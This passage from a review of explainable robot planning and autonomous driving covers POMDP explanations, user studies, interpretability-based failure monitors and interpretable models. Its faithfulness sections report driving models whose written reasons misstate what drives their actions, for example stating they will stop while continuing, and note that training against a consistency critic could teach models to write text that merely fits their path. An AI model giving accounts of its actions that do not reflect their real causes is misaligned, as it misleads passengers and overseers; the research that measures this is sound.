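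The figures give less weight to later events, so 0.731 does not mean a 73% chance of finding the person. Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the rescuer that the robot's plan finds the person about twice as often, but part of the difference between the figures may come from finding the person sooner.

The comparison is also biased against the rescuer's path, because that path is a fixed list of moves while the robot's plan responds to what the robot sees. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose the delivery robot asks for help at once, and the operator wants to know why it didn't edge forward first. Asking at once has an expected cost of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for the fixed plan "edge forward, then ask". But a robot that edged forward could stop if it saw a shoe and ask only if it didn't, which would have an expected cost of about 0.25. Comparing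 against the fixed plan would therefore make asking at once look right, even though edging forward first would have been better.

### Alternatives that the planner hardly considered

Planners that run simulations while the robot operates mostly simulate promising actions, so they may have little data on another action that a user asks about. If a planner simulated an action only 20 times and one simulation ended in a collision, the recorded collision rate would be 5%, even if the true rate is 1%.

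To explain why a planner did not choose an alternative action, *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) first runs extra simulations of that action. In its transport-service example, someone might ask why a passenger didn't get a different vehicle. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a language model to interpret the question. Their software checks whether the recorded search contains enough evidence, extends the search if necessary, and writes an answer from the number of tries, the estimated values and the risks.

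Extra simulations run after a decision can better show whether the choice was right, but they did not affect it. If they show that the alternative was better, a faithful explanation would be that the planner stopped simulating it after 20 tries. An investigator would need the original search record to learn this.

### Trade-offs between goals

People may agree with a robot about the facts but disagree with its priorities. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) studies a robot that carries packages through a building while limiting travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. The robot plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a simpler model than a POMDP, in which the current state is known but the outcomes of actions are uncertain.

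The software looks for alternatives itself, so the user doesn't have to name one. For each goal, it looks for another route that does better on that goal and that no other available route beats on every count. The robot then states what the alternative would gain and lose, and that it judged the gain not worth the loss. For example, it might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher. If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot has treated avoiding one collision as worth at least 12.5 minutes.

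In the experiment, 99 participants received a price list for time, collisions and intrusions, and judged whether the robot's route was the best one at those prices. Everyone saw the route and its expected results, and about half also saw the explanations. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 3.8. Odds are not probabilities, but the fitted model also gives the chance of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

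| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's priorities match the price list | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's priorities differ | 44% | 75% |

The explanations helped participants most where they most needed help. Participants' confidence also rose, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their judgments are better evidence of understanding than a survey of how well people feel they understand, because each judgment was either right or wrong. However, the explanations showed participants other routes with their expected results, so they could have evaluated those routes without understanding how the robot planned.

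### What a robot should tell its teammate

A robot can also give reasons before anyone asks. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) wrote sentence templates that software fills in from a robot's POMDP. Some templates turn the robot's belief into a sentence such as "I am 67% confident about this assessment," its observations into reports of what each sensor detected, and its observation model into statements of how often a sensor misses something. Others cover the chance of injury and the conflict between safety and speed.

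They tested some of these messages in an online simulation in which each participant searched the buildings of a town over three missions. A robot scanned each building and called it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and forced the team to start again. Some participants had a robot that was always right. Others had one whose camera sometimes missed gunmen, with these results:

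| Message from the faulty robot | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| With readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| With readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| With a confidence percentage | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.0% |

The two sensors were a chemical detector and the faulty camera. Someone who suspected the camera still couldn't tell whether a building was safe. The third sensor, a microphone, could pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera showed nothing. The confidence percentage helped similarly, because it fell when the sensors disagreed.

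None of the messages made a significant difference when the robot was always right. Wang and colleagues suggest that those participants never needed to question the robot, so they may not have read the explanations closely.

Trust in the faulty robot rose almost to the perfect robot's average of 6.46, although the faulty robot's recommendations were no better. The correct decisions show that people were also using the robot better; without them, the rise in trust would be a warning sign. But people who saw only a percentage rated their understanding of the robot's decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who saw no explanation. Although they could use the percentage to decide when to wear the gear, it contained no information about how the robot works, so they couldn't have told an engineer to replace the camera.

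The comparison has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the last two messages in a second round, after the two-sensor version failed to help. They also excluded 18 of 220 participants for incomplete data, all of them from groups that received explanations. The difference in mission success is large enough that these problems probably don't account for all of it.

### What the robot would have had to believe

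A contrastive explanation compares the chosen action with an alternative under the same belief. Software can also calculate which belief would have made the alternative the better choice.

Suppose the delivery robot has to reach a door and can try an alley it has never seen. The alley route is 20 meters if it leads through. If it is a dead end, the robot wastes 30 meters and then takes the street, which is 60 meters. With p as the probability that the alley leads through, trying it first has an expected length of

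20p + (1 − p)(30 + 60) = 90 − 70p

This is shorter than the street when p is above 43%. If the robot's estimate is 90%, it can explain, "I tried the alley because I estimated a 90% chance that it leads through. I would have taken the street if the estimate had been below 43%." Anyone who knows that the alley is a dead end can see that the robot compared the routes correctly but used a wrong estimate.

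One navigation method for partly explored buildings can explain why a robot chose one route over another. For each unexplored opening, a neural network uses camera images to estimate the chance that it leads to the goal and the distances involved. The planner uses these estimates to choose which opening to try first. If someone asks why the robot entered a classroom instead of following the hallway, the software adjusts the network in small steps until the planner prefers the hallway, then reports the estimates that mattered most. In one example, the robot would have followed the hallway if it had given the classroom a 10% chance of leading to the goal instead of 90%, and the hallway 95% instead of 75%.

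An engineer who agrees with the new estimates can keep the adjusted network. In 50 simulated runs that had gone badly, one such correction in each run improved overall performance by more than 25%. The explanation is faithful to the planner because it uses the same calculation that chose the route. But it doesn't show what in the camera image led the network to estimate 90%. Training can also push the estimates away from the true frequencies if that produces better routes, so the 90% may not be a calibrated probability.

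### Rules that summarize many decisions

An engineer in charge of a fleet may care more about the pattern in thousands of decisions than about any one of them. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* describes a way to find such a pattern. An expert writes a rule with a blank, such as "drive fast when the probability that the path is clear is at least __", and a solver fills in the blank so that the rule matches as many recorded decisions as possible.

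In the main robot test, a simulated robot drove along segments that were clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, without knowing which was which. The solver found that the robot drove at top speed when at least one of these conditions held:

- The probability of a clear segment was at least 91%.
- The probability of a heavily obstructed segment was at most 1.3%.
- The probability of a clear segment was at least 83.8%, and that of a lightly obstructed one at least 13.2%.

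The rule failed on 33 of 3,500 decisions. Most were near misses, but the software flagged four as unexpected. In the most extreme case, the robot drove at top speed when it gave each of the three possibilities a probability of about a third. The researchers had deliberately given the planner a wrong setting, and the rule helped them find the resulting errors.

The planner contains no 91% threshold. It chose each speed by running simulations, so the rule describes its behavior but did not cause it. The expert also influenced the result by requiring the first threshold to be at least 90%. The records may not show where a threshold lies. In the tiger problem, the solver found that the agent listened at up to 84.7% certainty and opened a door at 96.6% or above. It could not determine what the agent would do between those values, because a single roar can raise the agent's certainty from below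 that range to above it.

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) made such a rule part of the planner, blocking top speed whenever the belief is too far from satisfying the rule. With the planner's settings correct, the rule blocked top speed in only 7 of 3,500 steps, yet the average reward rose by 5.4%. In those 7 steps, the planner had run too few simulations to assess the risk well. "The rule blocked top speed" would be a faithful explanation there, because the rule changed the action.

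More recent work reduces what the expert has to write. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) searches a defined set of possible rules for the shortest ones that fit the recorded runs.

### Long plans and short explanations

A plan that reacts to what the robot observes has a branch for every sequence of observations. If each observation has two possible results, ten observations produce 1,024 sequences. A full account of the plan would be too long to read, but a short one may leave out the branch that the robot later follows.

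In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) shortened the explanation by covering only critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference. In one example, a robot on a grid can go east, which leaves an expected 5.7 squares to the destination, or south, which leaves 9.7. That four-square difference makes the state critical. The explanation omits moves from states where every action leads to an equally good route.

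Chen and colleagues showed several kinds of explanation to 100 people. Adding a reason, such as "because it leads to the shortest route", raised people's ratings of their own understanding. Listing only the critical moves saved time but lowered those ratings, and 57.7% preferred the full list, while 26.3% preferred the shorter one. The evidence on combining reasons with critical moves is unclear. Chen and colleagues write that the combination did not raise understanding as they had expected, but in summarizing the same results they say that contrastive explanations did raise it. Their maps were only ten squares by ten, so even the full list was fairly short.

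A better way to shorten an explanation may be to keep only the reasons relevant to the user's question. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested this with software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation includes only that it had its own card and preferred using that one.

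Across 1,000 randomly generated plans, full explanations grew longer as the plans did. Once the full explanations exceeded about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length. These agents' beliefs are either true or false, so an explanation for a POMDP would also need to include probabilities.

Winikoff then analyzed responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation, though it was accurate, were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

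Contrastive explanations can answer the wrong question. People preferred them in two scenarios, preferred full explanations in two others, and had no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the software contrasted this with tossing it in the air. The contrastive explanation therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which people may have wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative.

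The order in which a robot explains its plan also matters. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants had to work out what a simulated warehouse robot was doing as it revealed its plan one step at a time. They needed to hear much less of the plan when the robot began with the most informative steps. To be as effective, the robot had to reveal half the plan when it started from the end, and almost all of it when it started from the beginning. This suggests that the delivery robot would do better to say "I may need you to choose a path" than to list the moves that led up to the van.

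Software can also adjust the level of detail to the listener. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) uses a POMDP to estimate the user's state of mind and choose the combination of detail, tone and format that the user is most likely to accept in a plan explanation. Aiming for acceptance is risky for a robot that may be wrong, since people might accept a reassuring explanation more readily than one that exposes a mistake. A safer goal would be to help people correctly judge whether the robot's plan is the right one, which Sukkerd and colleagues measured.

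## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The planners in the last section choose an action by comparing scores for the alternatives, and software can build an explanation from those scores. A vision-language-action model (VLA) keeps no such list of scores. Many driving VLAs write a sentence or a paragraph about the scene, which might include "slowing for a pedestrian", and then output a path as a series of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds.

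Anyone who accepts that sentence as an explanation accepts two claims. The first is that the stated reason affected the action, so a different reason would have led to a different path. The second is that the pedestrian affected the stated reason, so the model would have written something else if nobody had been there. Either claim can be false while the other is true. A model could describe pedestrians accurately while its speed depends on something it never mentions. It could also act on what it writes, but write about pedestrians at every crosswalk because its training examples did.

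The usual scores test neither claim, because developers compare the text with reference answers and the path with what a human driver did. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models causal questions, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. A model's accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with the accuracy of its paths, though a sample of 13 models could easily miss a moderate correlation. Chembu and colleagues also distinguish what is visible from what affects the car's driving. A pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk may be in plain view and have no effect on the car's present speed, so an explanation that blamed the pedestrian would give the wrong cause even if it described the scene correctly.

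### Editing the written reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo. To find out whether the reason shapes the action, they proceeded as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a scene and outputs a path.
2. The researchers edit the text, leave the camera images and all other inputs alone, and have the model output a new path.
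3. They measure the average distance between corresponding points on the two paths.
4. They repeat this with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtract the result.

Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase matters because a model may react to any change in wording. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.5 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 meters, only 0.2 meters can be attributed to the change in meaning.

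Three of the edits changed the decision. A language model rewrote it (turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right, for example), a fixed template negated it, or the researchers pasted in a decision from another scene. Two other edits removed the content altogether, by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. For scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras. They used 799 scenes from one dataset, DriveLM, and 349 driving events from another, PhysicalAI-AV. These are the average shifts in meters, after subtracting the paraphrase from the text edits:

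| Model and dataset | Rewritten | Negated | Pasted in | Deleted | Filler | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 3.28 |

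On both datasets, removing the text changed AutoVLA's path more than changing the text's meaning did. AutoVLA seems to need some text in that position, but its path doesn't seem to depend much on what the text is about. ORION showed the same pattern, and rewriting its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This may be partly because ORION's planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the written words.

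Alpamayo-R1 reacted to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to negated or pasted ones. Only Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to all three, and its largest shift was only 19.5% of the shift from blanking the cameras. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture, but Alpamayo-1.5 had an extra round of reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the link between its reasoning and its driving. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving it is supposed to explain.

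Distance is a crude measure of this. An average shift of 0.64 meters could come from a few cars that carried out the new decision completely and many that ignored it. It would also be enough for a small sideways nudge but far too little for an emergency stop. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in self-driving cars, argue that such tests should look for the right kind of change, such as whether the car now yields. They add that changing irrelevant text should have no effect, and the paraphrase checks this.

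A weak reaction to edited text can also be good driving. If the text is changed to "the path ahead is clear" while the cameras show a person, the car should ignore the text. *GridDriver* (2026), however, reports that edits to its model's reasoning did change the planned path, and that sentences about a clear road risked overriding what the cameras recorded. Text that controls the car can be a faithful explanation, but mistakes in it then cause driving mistakes.

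### Removing the pedestrian

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the named object shapes the reason by erasing it from the camera images. They used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, checked the results by hand, and had each model write new reasoning and plan a new path. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They left out ORION because most scenes in its dataset had no single removable object that the model's reasoning would name as the cause.

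In every case the new text stopped mentioning the erased object as present or relevant, so the text does depend on the picture. But any model that describes what is in the picture would pass this test. The researchers did not erase objects that the text had left out, so the test cannot show that the named object mattered more than its neighbors. The new path also sometimes failed to carry out the maneuver in the new text. The researchers give examples of this but no rate.

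They then checked whether the original, unedited text at least described the original path. Among scenes where the text committed to left or right, they compared the stated side with the side on which the path ended:

| Model and dataset | Stated and actual side agree | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
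| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For both Alpamayo models, the stated side predicted the actual side no better than chance. The test may understate how well their text matches their driving, because the text often concerns small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road curving right will still end up on the right. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths end seven meters apart, so many of them are presumably turns rather than nudges.

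AutoVLA's text almost always matched its path, yet changing the meaning of the text barely changed the path. The text and the path most likely share a cause. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the words "turn left" and the left turn, without the words affecting the path. By contrast, Alpamayo-1.5's path responds to edits of its text, even though the text is a poor guide to where the car goes.

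### A hazard in the text but not in the braking

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, put stationary obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in simulation. A simple classifier using the model's internal visual data could almost perfectly tell scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without one. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random obstacle scene above a random empty one, was 0.998. Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

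The researchers changed one input at a time to see what the plan depended on. Deleting the record of the car's own recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect of all the changes tested. So camera blanking, which Manalu and colleagues used as their standard of comparison, itself has a small effect on planned speed.

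In another test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle eight meters ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the distance the car planned to travel grew by 0.41 meters. Turning the vehicle changes the picture as well as the text, so they treat this only as supporting evidence. But a passenger who read "stopping for the vehicle ahead" would have been badly misled. A faithful explanation would have been closer to "continuing because the car was already moving at this speed".

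The model could brake. When the researchers added a penalty for paths that hit the obstacle, without any retraining, the share of paths that hit it fell to 14.5%. The penalty used the obstacle's exact position, which a car on the road would have to estimate.

### Training for consistency

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. Writing out its reasoning first might help a model drive better even if that reasoning misstates why it turned. Under their strict definition, a model is faithful only if replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in its reasoning makes it turn right, and the image cannot restore the original decision by another route. The models that Manalu and colleagues edited fall well short of this standard.

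The first test was whether better driving comes with better reasons. An annotator compared two Alpamayo models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 samples, judging whether their texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later model's text was also better, but it often improved where neither text fitted the scene, and even where the earlier text was better. The training therefore improved the paths without reliably improving the reasons.

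Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to make five checks:

- whether the scene description fits the camera image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the chosen maneuver follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the maneuver
- whether the path also fits the justification directly

The last check catches a path that matches a label such as "lane keeping" but doesn't slow down as stated. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 40,000 examples to train the critic. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The critic reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on Gemini's labels.

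Reinforcement learning rewarded the driving model for accurate paths and for passing the critic's checks. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of its outputs were consistent overall, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for resembling expert reasoning and 43.4% for one trained on path accuracy alone. The gains of 4% and 18% that the researchers report are these differences in percentage points. The model trained with the critic had a slightly larger average path error than the one trained on path accuracy alone, at 4.32 meters compared with 4.17.

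The gain over the expert-reasoning model came from a better match between text and path. The expert-reasoning model was better at describing the scene, with 76.9% of its descriptions fitting the image, compared with 69.2% for the other model. Gemini also scored the final outputs, so part of any gain may be closer agreement with Gemini's scoring.

To test responses to rare events, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new model's text and path were both suitable and connected to each other in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. This reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes compared with three. The difference in paths alone is more convincing, with suitable paths in 31.8% of scenes compared with 15.4%. By either measure, the new model failed to respond suitably to most of the hazards.

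A model that passed all five checks every time might still not be faithful. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must be consistent if the checks are perfect, but point out that a consistent model need not be faithful. Suppose the delivery robot's camera picture feeds two separate parts of its network. One part writes "possible person behind the van, slowing down", and the other slows the robot. The description fits the picture, the reason fits the description and the slowing fits the reason. Yet if the sentence were deleted, the robot would slow exactly as before, because the picture, not the sentence, caused the slowing.

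Training against a critic could make such cases harder to spot. The model can raise its score by letting its text guide the path, or by learning to write text that better suits a path it would have chosen anyway. Pinocchio couldn't distinguish the two. Doing so would require edits like those of Manalu and colleagues on the newly trained model, but Foutter and colleagues judged only its outputs. Text that merely matches the path can still help a passenger know what the car is about to do.

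### Explanations from inside the policy

A model's written reasons are themselves outputs, so another approach is to explain its actions from the network's internal activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons in OpenVLA associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". Switching on "fast" neurons made a simulated arm move 28% further on average than switching on "slow" ones. Unlike reading the model's text, an intervention like this can establish that an internal concept affects the action.

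MIND, a method from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, uses such concepts to explain failures. Suppose a gripper closes short of a bowl. A bystander cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND looks for the answer in these steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the policy's activity from a few active parts at a time, splits that activity into thousands of features.
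2. A feature gets a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the named fact is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, including in attempts that played no part in the naming.
3. The researchers force some features on, to check whether they affect the robot's movements.
4. While the robot works, a simple formula raises an alarm when the pattern of named features departs from that of successful attempts. The formula also gives each concept's contribution to the alarm.
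5. A language model turns this record into a short note, using only concepts in the record.

If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the note reports that the policy decided to close too early.

In simulation, MIND's alarm had an AUROC of 0.991 with the model π0.5. It caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all of the internal activity, without naming any of it, scored 0.988, so restricting the alarm to named features did not reduce accuracy. On a physical arm, the main version's AUROC was only 0.70 when placing a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 when stacking cups, and either result could be due to chance. The best of the variants fixed in advance caught 8 of 11 stove failures, with one false alarm in 8 successes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to short recordings, because the operator ended failing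 attempts after about two seconds.

The method was much worse at naming the type of failure than at detecting it. The note was right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about a third of π0.5's failures in simulation, and 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could score. On OpenVLA, however, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp and the motion matched the record. The notes therefore mostly described the named features accurately, but those features covered too little to identify what had gone wrong. An engineer could reasonably use the alarm to choose which recordings to watch, but the note alone is not reliable enough to justify ordering a repair.

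In the forcing tests on OpenVLA, forcing a single feature made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps with that movement from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, however, forcing the feature named for one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%, even though the feature was reliably active when the arm was about to move that way. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts, but "the arm moved forward because its forward feature was on" would be a false account of what that feature does.

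### Explanations with their own uncertainty scores

Concept-based methods, like attributions, always produce an explanation, even a bad one. *BaTCAVe* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness. An engineer chooses a concept, such as darkness, and collects examples with and without it. The software records the network's activity for both groups and looks for a direction in that activity that separates them. The concept's score is the share of test inputs for which a small step in that direction would strengthen the action in question.

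Many directions may separate the two groups about equally well. BaTCAVe therefore samples a range of plausible directions and reports the average score with its spread. If the groups cannot be separated accurately, the engineer should discard the explanation. If they can, a wide spread means that several explanations remain possible, while a narrow spread means that the engineer can trust the explanation.

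The best example of BaTCAVe's use is a small wheeled robot that learned to avoid an orange box. Sagar and colleagues surveyed 20 engineering students, many of whom guessed that the network had learned to recognize orange. BaTCAVe gave darkness a higher score than orange, and the researchers confirmed that darkness mattered by gradually changing the box's brightness. An engineer who assumed the robot was responding to orange might have deployed it among pale obstacles, which it might not have avoided.

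The spread can change the meaning of a score. For a robot arm lifting a cube, the cube's position scored 0.98 ± 0.10 as an explanation of upward movement, and the orientation of the robot's hand scored 0.42 ± 0.49. A spread of 0.49 is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.42, so nearly every plausible direction must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. This suggests that the method could not determine whether the hand's orientation mattered, although the average alone would indicate moderate importance.

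BaTCAVe can only score the concepts people choose to test, with no guarantee that the right one is among them. Distant traffic cones were hard to test because they filled only a few pixels. BaTCAVe's uncertainty score applies to the explanation rather than the action, so an explanation can be very uncertain even when the robot is certain of its action.

### Whether stated doubt is real

None of these studies tested whether a robot's statement such as "I am unsure whether that is a person" reflects its actual uncertainty. Manalu and colleagues sorted the driving texts by speed and direction and had no category for doubt. Pinocchio checks whether statements fit together, and MIND's named concepts cover things such as grasping and movement. A model could pass all of these tests even if it added "I am unsure" only as a stylistic habit.

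Research on language models gives some reason to suspect that the uncertainty a system expresses doesn't match its actual uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to measure how well a model's wording matches its uncertainty. Software puts the same question to the model many times and counts how often the answers agree, then estimates how confident a reader would feel from the wording alone. If 60% of the answers agree and the wording suggests 95%, the gap is 0.35 and the score is 0.65. The final score gives every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that never hedged would get about 0.5. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, not much better than a model that never hedges.

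Models that also take in images show a related problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in their reasoning, and found that it did not systematically fall. In one model, Qwen3-VL, confidence changed by no more than two percentage points in 78.5% of cases. One wrong answer received a written confidence of 9 out of 10 after repeated self-corrections. None of these models was driving a vehicle, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) lists intermediate reasoning steps and tasks with images among the areas where hedging needs more study.

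The existing methods could be adapted to test stated doubt. Researchers could replace "I am unsure whether the shape is a person" with "the shape is a stack of boxes", leave the picture unchanged, and see whether the robot stops slowing down, after subtracting the effect of paraphrasing the original sentence. They could then move the van in the picture to hide more or less of the shape, and check whether the stated doubt rises and falls with the model's measured uncertainty, which would need to be calibrated first.

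Stated confidence is easier to tie to a robot's actions when the robot plans with explicit probabilities, because software can take that confidence from the planner's own belief, as in Wang and colleagues' search experiment. The driving VLAs in these tests have no number that is used for both the explanation and the driving, so for now a passenger has no good reason to treat "I am unsure" as the cause of anything the car does.

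## What readable models cost in performance

The sentences that driving models generate are weak evidence of why a car acted as it did. A company could avoid this problem by running a model that people can read, because the model itself would be the explanation. The usual objection is that such a model would drive worse.

The performance lost by requiring a readable model is the difference between the best available model and the best model that a person can read. If the best available model is a neural network that completes 95% of deliveries, and the best readable program completes 92%, the loss is three percentage points. Nobody knows what the best readable program is, so researchers compare one network with one readable model. The measured gap overstates the loss if they searched badly for the readable model, and understates it if they trained the network badly.

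### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organizations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it, so every post-hoc explanation differs from its model somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which.

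An explanation can also match a model's answers but be wrong about how the model reached them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The formula used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and similar facts, which correlate with race.

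Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest in records from one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one.

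The most general argument rests on what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Limited data rarely identifies a single best model. If very many different models come within a percentage point of the best, some of them are probably simple. Rudin offers this as a theory, and supports it by noting that quite different algorithms often do equally well on the same data. Even a large set may not contain a simple model, and finding one can be computationally very hard. The set is also related to epistemic uncertainty, because an ensemble measures how much good models disagree. An engineer who keeps one simple model and discards the rest can no longer measure that disagreement.

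Comparisons on a fixed dataset may also understate how well readable models perform. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and fix errors in the data.

### Camera images and the price of a weaker driver

Rudin's best examples use data with named columns, such as "age". A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and an engineer would learn nothing from a rule like "brake if pixel 48,210 is darker than 0.3". Rudin agrees that short rules over pixels make no sense and that deep learning brought major gains in vision.

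For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to choose a label. Such networks identified bird species about as accurately as the ordinary networks they were built from. A similar network might show a helper that it had matched the bottom of the dark shape to a shoe. But a neural network still computes the similarity score, so the helper would know which comparison affected the label but not why the two patches scored as similar.

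*Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole-vehicle system made of a chain of separate parts as easier to interpret than a single end-to-end network, but worse at using everything in the image.

A small loss of performance matters a great deal on the road. Suppose a fleet has 100 serious crashes a year with a neural driver and would have 105 with a readable one. Choosing the readable driver then means five more crashes a year, unless being able to read it helps engineers prevent at least five that they otherwise wouldn't. Rudin's experience with the electrical grid suggests that it might, though engineers also test and retrain neural drivers. Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but that statement is based on work in healthcare, criminal justice,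 energy and finance, not driving.

### Copying a neural policy into a tree

Engineers can look for a readable policy by training a neural one first and then copying it, which they call distillation. Much of this work builds on VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a neural policy, the teacher, by reinforcement learning.
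2. They run the teacher and record each situation with the action it chose.
3. They fit a decision tree to these records.
4. They run the tree. It makes mistakes and so reaches situations that the teacher never got into. The software asks the teacher what it would have done there and adds the answers to the records.
5. They fit a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
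6. They repeat steps 4 and 5, then keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 5 is

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

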